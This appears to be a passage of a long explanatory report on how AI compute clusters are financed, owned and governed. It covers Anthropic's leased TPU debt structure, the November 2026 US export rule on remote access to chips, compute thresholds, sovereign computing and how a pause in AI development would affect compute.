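| Oracle | Already | About −$5 to −6 billion |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet's cash shortfall came two quarters earlier than expected and Meta's came four quarters earlier, though a shortfall in a single quarter may not last. Amazon accounts for most of the total shortfall, and it takes in much of its cash in the fourth quarter. All five companies remain profitable because they pay for a server up front but spread its cost over several years in their accounts.

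The companies kept raising their spending plans during the year. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). By the end of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone were on track to spend as much as $740 billion. Comparing these four companies' figures with the five-company totals suggests that Oracle had spent around $50 billion in nine months, so all five could spend about $810 billion for the year. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy 21 GW of IT power, although some of the money goes on ordinary computing and on sites that will open later.

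The five companies first cut the cash they returned to shareholders. Murugaboopathy reports that their share buybacks fell by 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months, and that Alphabet and Meta stopped buybacks altogether. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and about $12 billion from selling shares. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. By mid-October, companies had sold about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds, about 90% more than in all of 2025.

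### How Anthropic borrowed without buying

AI developers have little spare cash and short financial records, so they seldom borrow in their own name to buy a cluster. Investors usually lend to a new company that owns the equipment, and the developer commits to renting it for years, with the rent repaying the loan. Much of this money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks or the public bond market.

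Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly all of that sum to two sets of loans. The larger is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, alongside the investment firm Blackstone and several banks. A company called AI XPV Platform borrows the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive and uses it to buy them, then leases them to Anthropic for five years.

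Three groups of lenders take losses in a set order. Two senior groups lent $6 billion and $24 billion, and a junior group lent $4.5 billion. Broadcom, which profits when customers install more TPUs, guarantees the senior loans up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The $24 billion group earns 5.75% interest, while the junior group, which has no guarantee, earns 8.5%. At the junior rate, the $24 billion loan would cost another $660 million a year. Part of that difference exists because the senior lenders are repaid before the junior group, so the guarantee itself saves less than $660 million a year.

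The table shows who would lose money if Anthropic stopped paying while the whole sum was outstanding and Broadcom then had the racks sold. Broadcom may instead take over the lease, in which case the losses could differ.

| Sale price of the racks | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $0 | $0 | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
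| $10 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The likely loss is smaller than the worst rows show, because Anthropic will have begun repaying the early stages before the last racks arrive. But a general fall in demand for AI would hurt all the parties at once. Anthropic would be short of revenue, used chips would sell cheaply, and Broadcom would have to pay out while its own sales were falling.

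The buildings have separate loans of $15.2 billion, spread over five sites:

| Project | Developer | IT power (MW) | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | $5.7 billion |

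A TeraWulf subsidiary owns the buildings at Lake Mariner, and TeraWulf has promised to finish them. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents them for an initial ten years and supplies the space to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The lenders still charge 7.75% interest, probably because construction could run late and Google's support has conditions.

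Debt seems to cover most of the programme's cost. At the $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's model, 1.43 GW would cost about $54 billion. The loans total $49.7 billion, or 92% of that. The comparison is approximate because the model assumes Nvidia servers, and TPUs may not cost the same. Still, it suggests that the owners have put in little of their own money, so losses would soon reach the lenders and guarantors.

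When a hyperscaler owns the cluster, its shareholders bear the loss if a tenant leaves, unless it finds another. If Anthropic left New Carlisle, for example, Amazon would still own the chips and owe the bills. Other electricity customers could also lose money if their utility had built lines for a site that closed.

### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' computing. The case is a fairly hard test of this because investors committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6% interest would take about $8.2 billion a year, nearly all of Anthropic's annual revenue at the end of 2025. By May 2026, the same payment would have been 17% of its annualized revenue, which exceeded $47 billion.

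The lenders have been right about Anthropic's growth so far, but developers still have to commit to capacity years before they know what they can sell. Anthropic's finance chief, Rao, says that one to two years ahead "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide". 24/7 Wall St. (2026) warns that a company that buys too much capacity could go out of business.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts more weight on finance. Data centres now cost more than companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so the agency expects the pace of building to depend on market sentiment, including what investors think AI will earn. The Information goes further and calls capital the main bottleneck. Its article introduces a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, cloud companies that would be the first affected by a shortage of capital because they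 have no other large business to fund their chips.

In October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell about 13% after its results and Meta's fell 7%, and investors worried that higher borrowing costs would make expansion more expensive, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Amazon nevertheless kept its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, and Alphabet and Meta raised theirs. The fall in share prices evidently wasn't enough to stop the building, though being unable to sell bonds might be.

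The limit matters more the faster computing is expected to grow. The IEA's forecast implies about 22 GW of new AI data centres a year, which would cost roughly $675 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The hyperscalers already spend more than that, so even flat spending could pay for this growth for a few years, until old chips need replacing. But Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's computing, quadrupling it every year would require total spending to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of the world's current annual output.

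A shortage of guarantees could limit these projects before a shortage of loans does. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW by 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. On the terms of the first loan, Broadcom could be liable for roughly $400–600 billion, less whatever the tenants had repaid. Lenders seem unlikely to treat a guarantee of that size from one company as safe. The plan probably needs more guarantors, or developers with records good enough to borrow without one.

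### Who would own a much larger supply?

Hyperscalers are the most likely owners of AI clusters for the next few years. Their share of AI computing has been rising, and the biggest sites due by 2028 include Microsoft's in Wisconsin, Google's Goodnight and Meta's Hyperion. But all except Microsoft now need outside money to keep expanding. Hyperscalers also rent from smaller companies. Microsoft, for example, is the listed user of a CoreWeave site in Texas and a site in Portugal where the cloud company Nscale owns the chips.

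AI developers could buy more of their own equipment as their revenue grows. Anthropic has reportedly taken a step in that direction by buying generators, but other companies still own the chips and buildings it uses. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts would cost over $450 billion to build, so OpenAI will almost certainly rent most of its capacity. Among the leading developers, only SpaceXAI owns its main sites. Its parent, SpaceX, reportedly plans to spend $278 billion on the Colossus data centres in 2027. That would pay for about 7 GW, but Epoch AI's records show Colossus 2 growing by only 0.3 GW that year. Most of the money would have to go to projects not yet visible in satellite images, and SpaceX may well spend less than planned.

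States own few of the clusters so far. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that Epoch AI's study of 500 AI supercomputers found that most belong to private companies. The largest Gulf-backed project in Epoch AI's records is Stargate UAE. Its site belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group part-owned by the sovereign fund Mubadala, and OpenAI is the tenant. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the site to open in December with 250,000 H100e and to reach 2 million in January 2028. The finished site would be larger than Colossus 2 is now, but equal to only about 4% of the AI chips sold worldwide through 2026. Gulf companies also rent computing abroad, and Epoch AI lists both G42 and Anthropic as users of Lake Mariner. Sovereign funds may have a larger part as lenders and shareholders, which a count of chip owners would not show.

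Ownership could also spread to a wider market of lenders and specialist landlords. This has already begun with buildings: several data-centre developers own the five sites in Anthropic's programme. For chips, the strongest evidence is the 20 GW plan of Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone. At about a million H100e per gigawatt, companies like AI XPV Platform would own 20 million H100e, as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. Banks, insurers and private-credit funds would supply most of the money, and AI developers would still be tenants.

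## Who can decide what the clusters are used for?

Companies and governments share control over what a large AI cluster does. The developer that rents the chips chooses the daily work, but chip companies can refuse to supply the developer, cloud owners can decline to renew its contract, and governments can forbid it to serve certain customers. American export control was the strongest of these powers in late 2026, because since November it had also applied to chips already running in other countries. Most limits on what developers do with their own clusters were still voluntary.

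### Suppliers, owners and tenants

Chip designers can stop selling to a customer. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing to Chinese firms. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the next month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia did not wait for the government, which still had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist as of November 2026.

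Megaspeed had probably received most of its Nvidia chips by the time Nvidia stopped selling to it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Investigators suspect that the company diverted chips to China, but nobody has proved it in court. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

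ASML and TSMC influence who can build a cluster, because they decide who gets scarce equipment and chips first. For example, ASML's expansion plans allow for Elon Musk's Terafab, while Google filled some of its data centres with Nvidia's processors because TSMC's supply was limited. But this influence gives the manufacturers no say over what a chip computes after delivery.

Cloud owners use contracts to decide who can use their clusters and on what terms. SpaceXAI could have kept Colossus 1 for its own models, but it rented the whole site to Anthropic, a competitor. Contracts can also settle who takes over a site if a tenant fails. At Lake Mariner, for example, Google can assume Fluidstack's lease. An owner has the most control before it signs a contract and when the contract ends.

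Developers make some of the decisions about how the clusters are used. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025, and it chose to use less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, neither of which required a regulator's approval.

### What governments can require

Governments have several powers over clusters, and only some of them concern the work itself:

| Power | Example | What it does | Force |
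|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Stops data centres from serving large Chinese customers without permission | Law |
| Reporting duty | EU AI Act | Makes developers notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Law |
| Audit | Texas, August 2026 | Holds up grid connections until ERCOT has checked the projects | Governor's order, with some voluntary answers |
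| Emergency power | Texas Senate Bill 6 | Lets ERCOT order sites with backup generators to draw less from the grid | Law |
| Accord | White House, September 2026 | Commits companies to internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary |

The two Texan powers cover electricity, water and ownership, so ERCOT has no reason to ask whether a site is used to train a model or to answer customers' queries. Under the laws in the table, governments can forbid some uses or demand information, but they cannot order the operator of a private cluster to run a particular job.

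Reporting duties usually depend on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra obligations apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes such thresholds as triggers that pick out the models most likely to be dangerous. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one for reporting in 2023, at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is still law. At 30% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 would pass it in

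*10²⁵ ÷ (1.475 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 11,400 seconds,*

or a little over three hours. The threshold therefore no longer separates the largest developers from much smaller ones.

The White House accord covers more of what developers do but has no legal force. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies had made similar promises before. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that only a few jurisdictions were turning such practices into law.

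### Which countries have enough electricity?

A government has more say over clusters on its own territory, but few countries could power a large share of the world's AI. American AI data centres may need 20–30 GW by late 2027, and Epoch AI compares the upper figure with the electricity supply of five countries. Epoch describes this as a comparison with "capacity", but its percentages are based on the electricity each country generated in 2024. A constant demand of 30 GW equals 263 TWh a year. The last column of the table below scales Epoch's percentages down to one site.

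| Country | 30 GW as a share of average generation | One 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.08% |
| United States | 5% | 0.2% |
| Japan | 25% | 0.8% |
| France | 50% | 1.7% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 3% |

The American share is slightly low, since Epoch AI also puts the country's total at around 500 GW, which would make the share 6%. Existing customers already use what the plants generate, so these percentages don't measure spare electricity. Still, they show that Britain could host a gigawatt site or two, but not clusters that together use as much power as America's.

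A country without large clusters can rent computing from one that has them, because distance matters little for most uses. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Self-driving cars and some games need faster responses. For most other work, the risk of relying on foreign clusters is that someone abroad may cut off access.

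### China has the power but not the chips

China generates about 1,200 GW of electricity on average, twice as much as the United States by Epoch AI's percentages, but it has far less AI computing power. Of the AI computing power that chipmakers have delivered since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to about 1% by 2028.

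Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips totaling 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined an estimate based on known cases of diverted chips with one based on the number of sellers inside China and how much they trade. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch's middle assumption is that about a quarter is detected.

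Trade records suggest that the flow is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Including smuggled chips, China had roughly 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. Even if all of them did as little computing per watt as those at Huawei's Horinger site, they would draw only about 4 GW, or 0.3% of China's average electricity generation. For China as a whole, chips are a tighter limit than electricity.

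### How the November 2026 export rule works

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing some of them. For example, shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users. The most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, are still banned.

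Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers (The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

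The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

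BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

*1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip*

*12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.*

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. At the efficiency of the newest sites, 760 H100e need only about two-thirds of a megawatt. Data centres that share computing or workloads count together, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's job between buildings.

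The rule also applies after chips are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting chips it already owns to a large Chinese customer, it needs permission from the US government. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027 (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). Online shops and social networks can keep using the chips to recommend products and posts.

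Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). A similar requirement applies to exports to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

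### Will the rule hold?

The legal basis is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one, as the law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed such a bill. BIS now claims its rules have barred these rentals since 2023, which would make years of apparently lawful business illegal.

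Enforcement has been weak before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited most countries to 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 advanced chips, according to Perkins Coie. That is about a thirtieth of what Colossus 2 has now. The Trump administration said within months that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, restricted chips worth billions of dollars went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies (The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026)).

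The policy could also change again. In the week the new rule came out, Trump suggested that the US might let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken them (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). China has threatened countermeasures, and it controls exports of gallium, germanium and other critical minerals (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

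The rule may also encourage smuggling. Chinese companies had less reason to buy smuggled chips while they could rent the same chips openly. A fall in rentals would therefore overstate how much computing China had lost.

### The case for governing AI through its hardware

Export control is one use of the broader idea that governments can regulate AI most easily through the computers it runs on. Anyone can copy software and data, but chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold from particular buyers. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. Controlling computing power could therefore help governments see who is developing powerful AI, direct resources towards uses they favour, and enforce other rules by cutting off those who break them.

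The clusters' size and power demand make the first of these easier, since satellites can pick out a gigawatt site and thousands of people from many companies help build it. Epoch AI concludes that such a project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. But a satellite image does not show who is using the chips or for what.

Regulators can use training computation as a first filter to identify general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that it is currently the best measure for this purpose, because it can be counted and tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks. Thresholds also exempt most developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that they are the best tool for limiting the burden of regulation, since small companies never reach them.

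This is a good argument for using computation to decide whom to inspect, but a weaker one for using it to decide what is dangerous. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar distinction in 2024 when he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost of developing a model or on its actual risks.

### Falling costs and scattered computing

Any fixed threshold covers less over time, because developers keep getting the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed for some dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need less than 10²⁵ in just over two years, and the European reporting duty would no longer apply to it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many harmless models too.

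Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", makes the counting harder still. One early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. Epoch AI points out that current policies usually count only the student's training computation, not the teacher's.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a dangerous ability will probably appear first in a very large model, so regulators would get an early warning, though it may be short. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. It had earlier found that the performance of leading models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

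Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of five 2 GW sites instead of one 10 GW site. Regulators can still easily see a 2 GW site, and the developer still knows the run's total size. Regulators have a bigger problem if the sites are in different countries and no government can inspect them all.

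Inference is much easier to hide than training. At 560 watts each, 10,000 digital workers need 5.6 MW, which an ordinary data centre can supply. A company could spread them over ten buildings without slowing them down. The American threshold for remote access is even lower, at two-thirds of a megawatt, so satellites are no use for enforcing it. BIS instead relies on data centres to find out who owns their customers and on suppliers to ask for the records. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which would help with the larger sites.

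Being able to see large clusters therefore helps most in identifying who could train a leading model, and much less in identifying who is using a finished one.

### Who controls the controllers?

The features that make computing easy to regulate also make it easy to control for other purposes. If a few suppliers can cut off a dangerous developer, they can also cut off a competitor or a critic. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares thresholds to the standard weights and measures that states introduced to make trade easier to oversee. Standards like these let officials see and do more, whether or not they use that power well.

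Under the November rule, one government's power now extends to chips that companies in other countries have already paid for. The rule took effect two months before the deadline for public comments. It also treats customers with American headquarters more leniently in the five countries that now need licences. There may be good security reasons for all of this, but foreign owners have little influence over it.

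Private control carries a similar risk. Five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI computing, and whoever controls a gigawatt of it might command the equivalent of a few million workers. An employer with a million human staff needs their cooperation, and some may refuse an order or report it. AI workers may not provide that check unless their developers build it in. The risk depends on how capable AI becomes, since today's systems cannot do most jobs without people.

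Dividing the powers would reduce both risks. Courts could review licence refusals, for example, and auditors could answer to someone other than the companies they inspect. Spreading ownership would also help, though it would leave regulators with more sites to watch.

### Public and sovereign computing

Some governments want to own clusters, or at least have them on their own soil. One aim is to give universities and small companies computing power they could not otherwise afford. Several governments already subsidise such access, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing essential in his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues. The other aim is sovereignty, so that no foreign company or government can switch off systems a country depends on.

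*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run the system. Operational sovereignty takes electricity, cooling, fibre-optic links and people who can see what the equipment is doing and change it. A country may have one kind without the other. It may also have enough power to run finished models but not to train large ones, which Cruzes would count as partial sovereignty. Cruzes gives networks a large role in his account. He is a network engineer at Ciena, which sells optical equipment, but he writes in a personal capacity.

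By either definition, most national clusters would still depend on the United States. An Abu Dhabi company owns Stargate UAE, but the tenant is OpenAI, and the UAE now needs American licences for advanced chips. Even a state that owns the land, the building and the processors may need the US government's permission to change who uses them.

The other objection to a national cluster is its cost, about $3.8 billion for 100 MW at $38 billion per gigawatt. A cluster that size would have around 100,000 H100e, 7% of what Colossus 2 has, and could run perhaps 180,000 digital workers. That is enough for research and many public services, but a government that wanted to train a leading model would have to spend far more and replace the chips every few years. Public computing is therefore easier to justify for running models than for competing to build the best one. Several countries could share a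 larger site, but each would then depend on the others.

### What would slowing AI development mean for computing?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the year's best-known call to slow AI development. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop building clusters or propose a ceiling on chips or gigawatts, though companies that agreed on a pace would need some way to measure it.

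Pauses so far have changed what the chips are used for without changing their number. OpenAI said it would pause training and evaluating its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had more safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Spending plans for data centres still rose in October.

If a pause stopped training but not construction, developers could use the idle chips to serve customers, so automation might speed up for a while. The stock of chips would also keep growing. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, a developer that kept its share of the stock could start a training run 2.6 times as large after a one-year pause.

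Limits on computing itself would avoid this, but they would be hard to check from outside. Suppose the leading companies agreed that no training run should exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 could reach that total in about 13 days at 30% of its peak speed, and satellite images would not show whether its chips were training a model or answering customers. Evaluators inside the company could check the records of what the chips had run. An international limit would require the United States and China to admit such inspectors to each other's sites or trust some other check. By China's account, the two presidents pledged closer cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen, three days after the United States announced its new export rule.
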